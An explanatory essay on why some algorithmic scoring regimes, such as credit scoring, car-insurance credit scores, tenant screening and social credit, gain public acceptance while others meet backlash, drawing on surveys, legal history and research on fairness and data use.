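# Why Some Algorithmic Scoring Regimes Gain Acceptance While Others Provoke Backlash

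## What is a scoring regime, and how can its acceptance be measured?

Lenders, insurers, landlords and governments give people numerical scores and treat them better or worse according to the result. A *scoring regime* consists of the score, the data behind it, the decisions that depend on it and the rules that govern its use. The term covers more than the score because the same score can be used in very different regimes. For example, a bank and a landlord may both check a person's credit score, and the person may accept the bank's use of it but sue the landlord.

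Several kinds of scoring regime have fared differently enough to be worth comparing. In *credit scoring*, lenders rate loan applicants on borrowing records that companies called credit bureaus collect from banks and card issuers. Applicants with low scores are refused or charged more. In *telematics*, insurers price policies on how people drive, as recorded by a device, a phone app or the car itself, so drivers stand to lose money. In *tenant screening*, landlords buy reports or scores on rental applicants from companies that compile credit, eviction and criminal records, and a bad report can keep an applicant from getting a home.

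*Social scoring* means rating people on their social behaviour or personal traits and treating them better or worse on that basis. The usual example is China's *social credit system*, a collection of national blacklists, local pilot scores and commercial scores whose stated aim is to reward trustworthy conduct. Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019), in *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, describe how people blacklisted for reasons such as tax evasion can lose access to high-speed trains, hotels and government programmes. Loefflad (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making Systems for Behavioral Regulation*, notes that most Chinese cities have rules for a local system but not all of them score individuals, and that residents choose whether to use the score although the data collection covers everyone.

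### A small invented scorecard

A lender's scorecard is a table of points. Real scorecards have more lines than the invented example below, and companies keep their exact formulas secret, but the weights of the FICO score, the best-known American credit score, give the general idea. Cristianini and Scantamburlo report that payment history counts for 35%, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and smaller factors for the rest. The example uses only the first three factors, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 65 points.

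| Factor | Best case | Middle case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | none: 50 | one: 30 | two or more: 10 |
| Share of card limits in use | under 30%: 30 | 30–70%: 20 | over 70%: 5 |
| Length of credit history | over 10 years: 20 | 3–10 years: 12 | under 3 years: 5 |

Suppose Dana applies for a car loan. She has six years of credit history (12 points) and uses 45% of her card limits (20 points). She has never paid late, but her card company once logged a payment a month after it arrived, so her file shows one late payment and she gets 30 points on that line instead of 50. Her total is 62, and the lender turns her down. With a correct file, she would have had 82.

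US law requires the lender to send Dana an *adverse action notice*, which companies must send to anyone they refuse or offer worse terms because of a consumer report. A lender can choose the reasons to list by finding where the applicant fell furthest below the maximum score. Dana lost 20 points on late payments, 10 on card use and 8 on length of history, so the main reason listed is a late payment on one of her accounts. The late payment did lower her score the most, but the record of it is wrong.

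### Four suspected causes

Dana's case helps to define four features that might explain why people resist some scoring regimes. *Contestability* is a scored person's practical ability to challenge the data, the score or the decision and have it changed. Dana has a fair amount of it because the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives Americans the right to correct errors in their credit reports. She can dispute the late payment, and once the bureau deletes it she can apply again with 82 points. But the correction does her little practical good if it comes through after the seller has found another buyer.

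*Opacity* means that people cannot find out whether someone is scoring them, what data the score uses, or how the data become a score. A person may know some of these things but not others. Dana knows that the lender scored her, and the notice tells her something about the data, but she never sees the table of points. In Consumer Reports' *Majority of Americans are Uncomfortable with AI in Employment, Housing, Healthcare Decisions*, a survey of 2,022 US adults from May 2024, respondents imagined that an AI program had decided whether they got a job interview. 83% wanted to know what information about them the program had used, and 91% wanted the chance to correct any errors.

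*Scope creep* is the use of a score, or its data, for a purpose other than the one it was built for. If a landlord or a car insurer also relies on Dana's 62, the card company's mistake affects her housing or insurance too. *Lack of alternatives* means that a person who refuses to be scored loses something they can hardly do without. Dana could refuse, save up and buy the car later, which is tolerable unless she needs it to get to work. A driver who turns down telematics, by contrast, can usually still buy ordinary insurance.

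### Two rival explanations

Perhaps none of those features matters as much as whether the data seem relevant and the result seems deserved. Dana would probably agree that late payments are relevant to a loan and that people should answer for their own. If the lender added a fourth line to the scorecard, with points for her friends' payment records, she would object even if it improved the lender's predictions. Relevant data can also produce a result that seems undeserved. Length of credit history may well help predict repayment, but a 22-year-old who scores badly on it has done nothing wrong.

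The most developed account of which data belong where is *contextual integrity*, the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum's principle that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which it was given. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes a flow of information by who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition on which it passes, such as the person's consent or a legal requirement. A flow that departs from the norms of its setting is presumed to be a breach, but it can still be justified when the new practice is weighed against the old norm in light of the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting.

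When a bureau passes Dana's payment record to a lender because she has asked for a loan, it breaks no norm. If the bureau sends the record to a landlord, both the recipient and the condition for sharing it have changed. This may still be proper, because one of Nissenbaum's examples of a proper flow is that building owners expect tenants to show their financial standing. A landlord who asks what Dana earns therefore breaks no norm. It is harder to say whether a score built for lending is the same sort of information.

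The theory has two weaknesses as an explanation of acceptance. First, Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms on the ground that they reflect a settled compromise, though she concedes that critics may call this naive. This gives an old scoring regime an advantage simply because it is old, and it would be circular to say that people accept credit scoring because it fits norms that decades of credit scoring helped to form. Second, the five items do not cover what a recipient does with the information. An insurer that gathers driving data to set prices and later uses it to dispute claims has changed the use without any new flow. Nissenbaum writes that she is increasingly persuaded that "use" may have to become a sixth item.

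The other rival explanation is *outcome favourability*, meaning how good the result is for the person who receives it. Dana's neighbour goes through the same procedure with the same lender, scores 82 and gets the car loan. If the neighbour calls the scorecard fair and Dana does not, perhaps each judgement just reflects the result that person got.

A long line of research on *procedural justice*, the perceived fairness of how a decision is reached, apart from what was decided, contradicts this. For *What Is Procedural Justice* (1988), the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven factors independently affected whether they thought the process was fair: how hard the authorities tried to be fair, their honesty, their politeness and respect for rights, the chance to present one's case, the quality of the decisions, the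 opportunity to correct errors, and the absence of bias. People who got what they wanted did rate the procedures as fairer, but the correlation was moderate, averaging 0.34 across measures of fairness. Judgments of fairness explained about 24% of the variance in satisfaction and in views of the authorities that results and expectations left unexplained. Results and expectations added only about 1% to what fairness explained.

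That gap is striking, but it does not show that procedure matters more than outcome, because the fairness measure combined the fairness of the process with the fairness of the result. Respondents also answered all the questions in a single interview, so a bad result may have made them remember the process less favorably. Tyler measured error correction only by asking whether people knew of an agency they could have complained to, and a third did. Knowing of such an agency is much less than being able to contest a decision. The politeness of a police officer also has no equivalent in a scorecard.

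### Signs of acceptance and backlash

*Acceptance* means that people use a scoring regime, or put up with it, without organised resistance, whether or not they approve of it. Approval is a favourable opinion, which polls try to measure. *Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that a scorer is entitled to score them and act on the result, whether or not it actually is. If Dana applied for another loan next year and thought the scorecard crude, but still believed that a bank may check on people before lending to them, she would accept the regime and regard it as legitimate without approving of it. *Backlash* is resistance that goes beyond complaint and burdens the scorer, such as protest, lawsuits, penalties, withdrawal or a ban.

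Survey answers are the usual evidence of approval. Voluntary take-up is better evidence of acceptance, at least where people could easily have said no, as many drivers who sign up for telematics could. Compliance is ambiguous because someone may pay a bill early to protect a credit score while hating the score. Evidence of backlash is easier to interpret. Renters have sued the screening companies RentGrow and CoreLogic after software confused them with people who had criminal convictions and similar names. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) reports that Amsterdam suspended Smart Check, which gave welfare applications a risk score for fraud, after criticism from advocacy groups and legal scholars. Legislators can also ban a practice, as the European Union has done with some forms of social scoring.

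These signs can conflict. Checkbook's *AI and Algorithms Increasingly Control Our Financial Fates* reports that, in the 2024 Consumer Reports survey, 66% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI making lending decisions and 69% with AI screening tenants. The two levels of discomfort are almost the same, yet Americans mostly put up with credit scores and take tenant screeners to court. A lawsuit does not require majority opposition, only a few determined plaintiffs, a statute and a lawyer willing to take the case.

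### Resignation

People may also go along with something they dislike because they think resistance is useless. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, the communication scholars Draper and Turow use the term *digital resignation* for when people want to control the information that companies hold about them but feel unable to do so. They regard it as a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine company practices encourage it. In an interview with the University of Sydney, Draper added that this feeling of powerlessness can discourage people from acting together. If so, resignation suppresses the signs that observers would use to recognise backlash.

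In *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues (2023) measured resignation in a 2022 survey of 2,014 American adults. They classed 74% as resigned, meaning that these respondents agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers learn about them online and that they had come to believe they had little. They also asked whether respondents would give a supermarket personal information in return for discounts. Of the 47% who said yes, 81% were resigned and only half believed such trades were acceptable.

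The researchers conclude that people hand over their data out of resignation much more than belief in a fair bargain. The numbers support only the weaker claim that resigned people were somewhat more likely to take the discount. Since 74% of the whole sample was resigned, roughly 68% of those who did not take it must have been resigned too. The survey does establish that agreement to a data trade is poor evidence of approval. It concerned marketers, though, and people may feel differently about a lender they have approached themselves.

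### What weakens each measure

Survey results depend heavily on the question. When Pew Research Center (2018) described a personal finance score to Americans, 54% thought it would be effective at identifying good customers and 32% thought it fair to consumers. A company defending the score and a campaigner opposing it could each quote an accurate figure from the same survey.

Who pays for a survey also matters, but the results don't always favor the funder. Insurity, which sells software to insurers, found that 44% of consumers would be less likely to buy a policy from an insurer that uses AI, an unfavorable result for its own customers, according to Claims Journal's *Survey Shows Declining Consumer Confidence in AI for P/C Insurance* (2025). Facebook funded the 2022 resignation survey with an unrestricted grant, and the researchers still called companies' use of people's data illegitimate.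 Industry funding is a reason to check the wording and the sample, but it doesn't determine which way a result leans. Fear is a more serious problem. Surveys in China find high support for social credit, but people who live under an authoritarian government may be careful about what they tell a stranger.

Hypothetical questions also have a weakness, because people have to guess how they would feel. Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), with 4,073 US adults, found that only 20% would be comfortable with AI approving or denying mortgages, and 28% with an algorithm that sets car insurance premiums from data the car collects. Yet among people who said they had been subject to an automated credit decision, 37% felt positive about it and 34% negative. This doesn't show that fear fades with experience, because the decisions may have been about something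 smaller than a mortgage, such as a store card, only 16% of the sample knew they had been subject to one, and many of those who felt positive had presumably been approved.

*State surveillance in the digital age* (Turha, Vrhovec and Bernik, 2024) is at the weak end of the range. It reports a survey of Slovenians about a "trust register" resembling China's system. Slovenia has no such register, and the 147 respondents were volunteers from Facebook and Instagram, with an average age of 32. The results can suggest which attitudes go together, but not how many Slovenians would accept being scored.

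An average can also hide the views of the people a system assesses. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain whether they would accept quicker AI decisions on benefits if these came with more wrongful refusals. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants. Non-claimants overestimated how far claimants would trust the AI, even when paid for accurate guesses. Only about a fifth of the American sample received benefits, so a national approval figure mostly reflects the views of people the system would not assess.

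*The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke, Farzan and colleagues, 2023) shows that approval can vary widely by sector even when the government and the respondents stay the same. In April and May 2021, it asked residents of the Pennsylvania county, which includes Pittsburgh, whether governments should use algorithms in various sectors. For transport, 71% agreed, compared with 55% for public health and 37% each for social services and criminal justice. The most common worry, at 73%, was opacity, meaning that little is made known about how an algorithm works. Respondents also worried about scope creep, with 65% concerned that outsiders might get access to the data. Across non-White groups, 17–21% of respondents strongly disagreed with using algorithms in criminal justice, compared with 7% of White respondents.

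The sample limits the conclusions we can draw from this survey. The researchers invited 7,982 people from a registry of research volunteers and weighted the 1,566 completed responses to match the county's population. Most respondents also had little knowledge on which to base their answers. Only 8% said they knew of any algorithm that the city or county used, though about two thirds recognised at least one when shown a list, most often the smart traffic lights.

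Those traffic lights are also the main obstacle to explaining the gap between sectors. They manage junctions without scoring anyone, while the county's pretrial risk assessment can affect whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. Transport and criminal justice differ in their stakes, in whether people receive individual scores, and in how people already feel about the officials in charge. A single approval figure does not separate the effects of these differences.

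Comparing credit scoring, telematics, tenant screening and social scoring raises the same problem on a larger scale. There are six candidate explanations for only four regimes, which also differ in age, in law and in whether a company or a state does the scoring, so almost any of the explanations could be made to fit. Stronger evidence comes from changes within one regime, such as a new right of appeal or a score that spreads to a new use, and from experiments that vary one feature at a time. Loefflad has run such experiments with replicas of social scoring, changing how transparent the system is while keeping the score within its own domain. These experiments are less realistic, because a bad score in a laboratory has little effect on a participant's life outside it.

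## Why did credit scoring survive the outcry against credit bureaus?

In the late 1960s, journalists and members of Congress attacked American credit bureaus for keeping secret and inaccurate files on most of the country. Ten years later, lenders were using those files to score applicants, and today seven in eight adults have a credit record that can be scored. People may have stopped objecting for several reasons. The order of events helps to narrow these down, because anything that happened afterward can't have been the cause.

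### From gossip to statistics

In the 1870s and 1880s, shops were selling on credit to customers they no longer knew personally, and merchants began to share lists of people who did not pay. Businessmen then founded the first consumer credit bureaus. *Credit Scoring in the United States* (Kiviat, 2019) describes how the bureaus' agents asked around about people's debts, drinking and gambling, and sold what they heard to retailers, landlords and employers. Department stores also had credit managers, who interviewed applicants and noted their dress and manner.

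In the 1930s some lenders, most notably the Chicago mail-order company Spiegel, started to score applicants by points instead. Applicants earned points for occupation, marital status, race, income and neighbourhood, and anyone above a set total got credit. Professionals received more points than labourers, and home owners more than renters. These tables worked like Dana's scorecard in the previous section, but their designers chose the items partly by their own ideas of good character.

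Lenders were the first to resist credit scoring. David Durand, a doctoral student, brought statistics to lending in 1941. He collected loans from several dozen banks and finance companies, divided them into good and bad, and used discriminant analysis to find the weighted combination of traits that best separated the two groups. In his data, the size of the down payment mattered more than income, and women were better risks than men. Academics were interested, but lenders mostly ignored him. In the late 1950s Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, offered its scorecards to 50 banks and finance companies and got one reply. Credit managers did not want to give up judging character, and most loan records were still on paper.

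### The outcry

Credit bureaus were widespread by 1960, but they were local. Hunt (2005), in *A Century of Consumer Credit Reporting in America*, notes that they issued 60 million reports that year using filing cabinets, postage meters and telephones, and that even the largest kept files for only a handful of cities. In 1965 Credit Data Corporation opened the first computerised bureau, in Los Angeles, and its rivals rushed to computerise too.

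Congress came across the credit bureaus almost by accident. According to Lauer's *Database Panic*, a committee formed in 1966 to investigate a proposed federal database, which politicians denounced as Orwellian. The government dropped the plan, but the hearings revealed that private companies were already keeping the public under surveillance. At a 1968 hearing, Credit Data's president said that the company could retrieve any of its 20 million files in two minutes, and committee members thought he was joking.

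In the most notorious episode, in March 1969, CBS News set up a fake company with a rented mailbox and wrote to 20 credit bureaus for reports on people picked at random from telephone books. Ten bureaus sent the reports without further questions. *The Fair Credit Reporting Act* (1971), a note in the Duke Law Journal, recounts this and lists the problems a Senate committee had identified. People could not find out that a bad report was harming them, see what was in it, get mistakes corrected or live down an old failure. The files also held sensitive personal details that had little to do with credit.

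### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act gave people

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970, and it took effect on 25 April 1971. The Act required a lender that turned down an applicant to send an adverse action notice with the credit bureau's name and address. Hunt notes that some bureaus had previously discouraged lenders from naming them, or even from disclosing that there was a report.

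Dana could then visit the bureau and bring someone with her. Staff had to tell her the "nature and substance" of everything in her file except medical information, explain it, and name anyone who had received a report on her in the past six months, or two years if the report was for a job. The bureau could not charge her if she asked within 30 days of hearing about the refusal.

If Dana disputed the late payment, the bureau had to reinvestigate unless it had reasonable grounds to think the complaint frivolous. It had to delete anything that proved wrong or it could not verify and, if she asked, tell recent recipients of the report. If the bureau kept the entry, she could add a short statement of her side, which it would send with later reports. Even an accurate record of a late payment expired after seven years, and a bankruptcy after 14.

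The Act's protections were limited. Dana had no right to handle the file herself. Investigators could still question her neighbours about her character and way of life if she was notified that they might, and the bureau did not have to reveal which neighbour had said what. A mistake in the file did not itself break the law, because the Act required only reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. Lenders who supplied bad data had no duties under the Act until 1996, when, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2020), Congress also gave bureaus 30 days to investigate disputes. Senator William Proxmire, who did much to get the Act passed, listed fourteen rights that it gave consumers, but a right to stay out of the files was not among them.

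### Scoring as a defence against charges of discrimination

Lenders routinely scored applicants by race into the early 1970s. One scorecard that Kiviat cites gave 7 points for being white, 4 for being Hispanic and none for being Black. Lenders also commonly required married women to get their husbands' permission to borrow.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned discrimination by sex and marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, implemented the Act through Regulation B, which separated "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring systems from all other ways of deciding, which it classed as judgmental. To qualify as statistically sound, a system had to be based on data comparing creditworthy with uncreditworthy applicants, serve a legitimate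 business purpose such as reducing bad debts, use accepted statistical methods, and be retested regularly, according to *Credit scoring*, the Federal Reserve's testimony to Congress (Braunstein, 2010).

Formally, this status did little more than allow a lender to use age as a predictive factor, since no system of either kind could count race or sex. In practice it helped lenders more, because bank examiners also used the standard as a benchmark for fair lending in cases where age played no part. A lender accused of refusing a woman because of her sex could produce a table of points that applied to everybody and did not include sex, whereas a lender that relied on a credit manager had to defend the manager's reasoning. Kiviat argues that this pushed lenders towards scoring, and by the end of the 1970s Fair Isaac's president had told Congress that they used it in 20 to 30% of credit decisions.

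From 1977, the "effects test" in Regulation B limited this defence. The test let applicants challenge a neutral-looking rule if it fell much harder on a protected group and had no legitimate business justification. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The test mattered because lenders who could no longer ask about race could still score postal codes, which largely tracked race.

In 2007 the Federal Reserve tested whether credit scores contained proxies for traits such as race and age. Its staff combined the credit records of more than 300,000 people with demographic data from the Social Security Administration and built a scoring model. They then rebuilt the model using a single racial group. Race doesn't vary within such a sample, so an item that predicted default only because it tracked race would lose its weight. Average scores for each group barely changed, which is good evidence that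 the original model was not relying on proxies for race. Length of credit history was partly a proxy for age, though it also predicted repayment in its own right.

Scores were still unequal. Kiviat reports from the same Federal Reserve study that 52% of Black Americans and 30% of Hispanic Americans were in the lowest fifth of scores, compared with 16% of white Americans. People with identical files get identical scores, but building a good file is much harder with insecure work and no wealthy relatives to help in an emergency.

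The limit is now in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B in 2011, removed the effects test in April 2026. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB reasons that the Act's text contains no language about effects and that the old rule relied on congressional reports instead. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The change took effect on 21 July. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. They are asking the court to restore a check on lenders' policies, not to stop lenders from scoring people.

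### Freddie Mac and the secret number

Freddie Mac brought credit scoring to the mortgage market in 1995 with a single letter to lenders. The government-backed agency, which buys home loans from lenders so that they can lend again, announced that it would use FICO scores to classify loans, with 660 as the line between prime and subprime. The decision surprised even Fair Isaac. Borrowers had no say in it, and most could not find out which side of the line they were on.

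Federal law did not help consumers see their scores. The Credit Scoring Site, a small private website, pointed out that the Fair Credit Reporting Act mentioned scores in only one sentence, which exempted them from the bureaus' duty to disclose what was in a file. Fair Isaac wanted to keep the exception because it worried that people who knew the formula would game it. In *Full Text of Letter from Fair, Isaac & Co. to a California Legislator*, McCorkell also argued that only a lender could put a score in context and that disclosure by credit bureaus would "inevitably" cause more confusion and frustration.

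In 2000 California's state Senate voted 31 to 1 for disclosing credit scores to home-loan applicants, according to American Banker's *In Brief*. Some lenders, as well as consumer advocates, had criticised the secrecy of scores, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Actions Aim to Open Credit Scores*. The right took effect on 1 July 2001, and Consumer Reports said in a press release that year that no other state had one. Members of Congress from both parties also supported disclosure, and in 2003 Congress gave all Americans access to their scores for a fee, along with a free copy of their credit report each year.

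McCorkell was partly right about confusion. Lenders use different formulas and data, so one person may have dozens of scores, and the score a consumer buys can differ from the lender's by enough to move someone from prime to subprime. Fair Isaac feared that people would game their scores, but Kiviat cites a field experiment with student-loan borrowers as evidence that people who know their scores start to behave more as lenders would like. Fair Isaac has since advertised during the national football championship to remind people to check their scores.

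### Why people put up with it

Disclosure came too late to explain why credit scoring first survived, because lenders had been scoring applicants in large numbers for more than 20 years by the time Californians won the right to see their scores. Secrecy may even have protected scoring, since people don't campaign against a number they have never heard of. But when scoring became public knowledge, campaigners asked to see their scores rather than demand an end to scoring.

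Legal rights fit the timing better, since the Act followed the outcry almost at once and scoring spread after it. But the rights covered the files, not the scores, and few people used them. According to Hunt, consumers asked for about 9 million of the 450 million reports that bureaus produced in 1989, or 2%. The Act also didn't stop the abuse that CBS had exposed, and that same year a reporter got Vice-President Dan Quayle's credit report by pretending to have a job for him. The law more likely affected what people demanded. Congress responded to later waves of complaint, in 1996 and 2003, by strengthening the existing rights, so critics could win something without attacking the whole system. Separately, experiments can test more directly whether a right to dispute a score makes people more willing to accept it.

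Scoring also seems to have survived partly because it replaced something worse. The computerised files that alarmed Congress left out gossip. Credit Data's president told the 1968 hearing that the company did not want "qualitative opinion", and bureaus began to record late payments in standard codes for 30, 60 or 90 days. Later scores used only bureau data, which did not include income or occupation. People could now see a bad score as a result of how they had paid their bills, not of their job or their neighbours' opinion of them. This supports the idea that people accept scores when the data seem relevant and the result seems deserved. But the evidence comes mainly from lenders, legislators and the industry. Nobody seems to have asked borrowers in the 1970s whether they preferred the scorecard to the credit manager's judgment.

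Scoring was not better than the credit manager in every way. Tyler's Chicago respondents cared about having a chance to present their case, and an applicant could at least talk to a credit manager. Some of that personal contact has survived. In a 2007 study that Kiviat describes, loan officers often looked for the story behind a middling or low score and were more lenient with applicants who were polite and punctual.

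Wider access to loans gave many people a reason not to complain. Only 16% of households had a general-purpose credit card in 1970, and 68% did by 1998. Hunt reports estimates that scorecards cut delinquency by 20 to 30% compared with human judgement, or let lenders raise approvals by a similar proportion at the same risk. Other things changed too, including the rules on interest rates, and Kiviat considers it hard to say how much scoring increased lending overall. Even so, people who get a loan rarely think about the credit bureau, while those who are refused often blame it, so people with a grievance are a minority as long as most applicants succeed.

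Scores made credit easier to get by letting lenders charge risky borrowers more instead of refusing them. In the 2000s, investors also treated scores as a mark of quality on bundles of mortgages that later collapsed. The collapse might have discredited scoring, but lenders kept using it.

Habit and a lack of alternatives better explain why credit scoring has lasted than how it gained acceptance. A bureau is more useful to a lender when more lenders report to it, because only a full record shows everything an applicant owes. This helped a few bureaus dominate, and by the 1980s the three largest covered practically all borrowers. Since then, people who wanted a mortgage could hardly avoid them, though federal student loans and pawnshops don't depend on scores. But a lack of alternatives cannot be enough to produce acceptance, because renters also have little choice about being screened, and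 they sue over it.

Borrowers who think their score undervalues them mostly try to raise it, according to research that Kiviat cites. This behaviour is consistent with either acceptance of the terms of credit scoring or the digital resignation that Draper and Turow describe.

### Errors and missing scores today

People are complaining about the files more than ever. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts 6.6 million complaints about financial companies in 2025, almost 19 times as many as in 2019. Of these, 5.8 million (88%) were about credit and other consumer reports, and the most common problem was incorrect information. Some people wrote that they had lost jobs or apartments because of errors.

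The number of complaints overstates what looks like a second outcry, partly because one person can complain about all three big bureaus and a lender in a single session. The CFPB also blames credit-repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries removed, as well as advice on social media and, more recently, AI tools that make complaints easy to produce. In July 2026 it changed its complaint process partly to deal with such abuse (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*). The bureaus and lenders have an interest in calling complaints spurious, yet they reported providing some non-monetary relief, such as a correction, in 40% of these cases. That figure doesn't measure errors either, because bureaus must delete entries that nobody verifies in time. In 2002 they did so for 16% of disputed items, while the companies that had supplied the data found 10% to be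 wrong.

Older but better evidence on errors comes from a 2013 FTC study, which found a mistake on at least one of the three main credit reports for one consumer in five. Most mistakes probably do little damage. In 2004 simulations summarised by Hunt, Federal Reserve researchers found that deleting a wrongly recorded debt collection raised about half of the affected scores, by an average of six points. The effects were larger for people with low scores or short records. The damage therefore falls mainly on people whose access to credit is already poor, which may be why such common errors have not united consumers against scoring.

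Other people have no credit score to object to. Kambara and Luce (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, calculate that in December 2020 about 7 million American adults, or 2.7%, had no credit record. Another 9.8% had a record that was too old or too thin to score, bringing the total without a score to roughly 32 million. They also cut a widely quoted estimate of adults with no record in 2010 from 26 million to 13.5 million, because the original data had left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, collections or closed accounts.

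Since the mid-2000s, legislators, regulators, lenders and scoring companies have treated the lack of a credit score as an injustice and tried to fix it by adding rent, phone and utility payments to credit files. Congress had the opposite concern in 1968, when it was alarmed by how much the bureaus knew about people. The companies that want to add this data stand to gain customers, however, and a person who goes from no score to a subprime one may mostly get offers of expensive loans.

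## Why do people who accept credit scores in lending object to them elsewhere?

Car insurers use credit records to predict who will file claims, landlords to guess who will pay the rent, and hospitals to decide whose debts to pursue. According to Kiviat, credit bureaus have sold files to employers and insurers for more than a century, and federal law expressly permitted both uses in 1970. If lending is their proper purpose, all of these other uses are scope creep. They make a good test of what people object to, because the records stay the same while the purpose changes. People who accept the records in one setting but object to them in another cannot be objecting to the records alone.

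Car insurance offers the most evidence. Fair Isaac sold insurers a score for home policies in 1993 and one for car policies in 1995. The fifteen largest American car insurers, with 72% of the market, were all using such scores by 2007, when the FTC published *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, a study that Congress had ordered.

### How a credit record becomes an insurance score

Insurers use a different score from lenders. It draws on the same kinds of records, such as late payments, bankruptcies, the share of card limits in use and the length of credit history, but weights them to predict claims instead of missed payments. To build a *credit-based insurance score*, an analyst takes old policies whose losses are known, looks up each customer's credit record from the start of the period, and searches for the combination of factors that best predicts the losses.

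Most models predict the loss ratio, which is an insurer's claims payments divided by its premiums. Suppose two groups of drivers each pay $1 million in premiums. The insurer pays $600,000 in claims to the group with clean credit and $800,000 to the group with late payments, so the loss ratios are 0.6 and 0.8. The premiums already account for age and driving history, so the gap suggests that credit records contain something those factors miss. To equalize the ratios, the insurer would charge the group with late payments a third more. This reasoning works only if the original premiums reflected the other risks accurately.

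Dana, the applicant whose card company wrongly logged a late payment, would fall into the more expensive group. She could dispute the error, but if she really had paid late, she might still wonder what a late card payment has to do with her driving.

### One record, two purposes

Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, asked 1,095 American adults about lending and car insurance in a YouGov survey in February 2019. In one scenario, a car insurer wanted to predict who would file claims, and would charge those people more or refuse to cover them. In the other, a lender wanted to predict who would fail to repay on time, and would charge those people more or turn them down. Respondents saw both scenarios in random order and rated 16 kinds of data in each, on a five-point scale from very unfair to very fair. Ten of the 16 appeared in both scenarios.

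Kiviat also told respondents that the company's statistical analysis showed every kind of data on the list helped to predict claims or missed payments. This probably made the ratings more favourable. It also makes them more useful, because respondents had already heard that the data was predictive, which is insurers' main defence of credit-based pricing. The table gives the share who called each use somewhat or very fair.

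| Kind of data | Used by a lender | Used by a car insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Credit report or score | 68% | 36% |
| Speeding tickets | 33% | 75% |
| Record of paying rent on time | about 75% | not asked |
| Accident history | not asked | about 75% |
| How hard a person brakes, accelerates and turns | not asked | 50% |
| Where or when a person drives | not asked | about 30% |

Approval of credit data fell by almost half when a car insurer, rather than a lender, used it. Approval of speeding tickets was higher for insurers, so respondents were not simply more lenient towards lenders. Web history, social media activity and grocery purchases had the lowest approval in both scenarios, alongside race and sex, even though, unlike race and sex, they record what people choose to do. Companies often defend using such data on that ground.

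Familiarity might explain part of the gap, since most people know that banks check credit. By 2019, car insurers had used credit scores for more than twenty years without gaining public acceptance, but many drivers may never have heard of the practice, so the survey results don't rule out this explanation.

Opinion on driving data was split, with 20% calling it very fair for an insurer to track how a person drives and 19% calling it very unfair. Respondents to the 2025 Consumer Reports survey were less comfortable with such pricing, but this does not necessarily mean that opinion has become more negative since 2019. The later question asked about comfort instead of fairness, mentioned an algorithm, and did not separate braking from location.

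### The reasons people wrote

Kiviat also asked respondents to explain some of their ratings, and asked 182 of them about credit scores in car insurance. People who thought a use fair mostly wrote that the data were related to what the company wanted to predict. A few relied on the statistics, but far more reasoned about how people behave. Some argued by analogy, reasoning that someone who pays the cable bill late will probably pay a loan late too. Others argued from character, such as one who expected people responsible with credit to be responsible drivers.

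Arguments from character can connect behaviors that analogies can't, but they are easier to reject. A late cable bill resembles a late loan payment, but it has no obvious link to a car collision, so only a general trait such as recklessness can connect the bill to the collision. People who doubt that such a trait exists have little reason to think the data is relevant. One respondent wrote that missing a card payment, or even losing a house to foreclosure, would not affect how safely they drove.

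People who called a use unfair often said the data was irrelevant, but their most common objection was that it lumped together people who deserved different treatment. Someone may have moved house five times because of evictions or because of military transfers. A low credit score can come from overspending or from medical bills. One respondent wrote about night-driving data, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." People seldom raised this objection to data on hard braking, although careful drivers sometimes brake hard to avoid an accident.

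Kiviat concludes that people object to being grouped with people who behaved worse than they did, not to paying for a group's average behaviour as such. Some answers fit this conclusion less well. One person, who had moved often when young and never failed to repay a loan, accepted that counting how often borrowers have moved might work for a lender in general but found it grossly unfair to individuals. That complaint applies to any prediction based on averages, so better grouping would not fully resolve it.

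Kiviat did not tell survey respondents how the company had obtained the data, whether anyone had consented, or who would end up paying more. Most Americans also already regard both purposes as legitimate, so the ratings may be more favorable than those a less familiar prediction would get.

### Exceptions for misfortune

*The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (Kiviat, 2019) examines American policymakers' resistance to credit-based insurance scores. According to The Society Pages, a sociology website, Kiviat read thousands of pages of records and studied 28 hours of testimony from inquiries by states, Congress and professional bodies.

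Insurers relied on what they call actuarial fairness, the idea that a price is fair if it matches the customer's expected claims, and that any data that improve the match are fair to use. Policymakers also wanted to know why credit predicted claims and whether people with bad credit had brought it on themselves. Insurers therefore repeatedly described credit scores as a sign of personal responsibility, which gave the correlation a cause that policymakers could accept. Resistance was stronger where the likely cause was not the customer's fault.

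Policymakers responded by trying to add exceptions to insurance rules for "extraordinary life circumstances", such as the death of a spouse or child, so that insurers would not penalise customers for the resulting damage to their credit. Kiviat calls this de-commensuration. A score puts everyone on a single scale, and the exceptions take some people off it because the same number means something different in their case.

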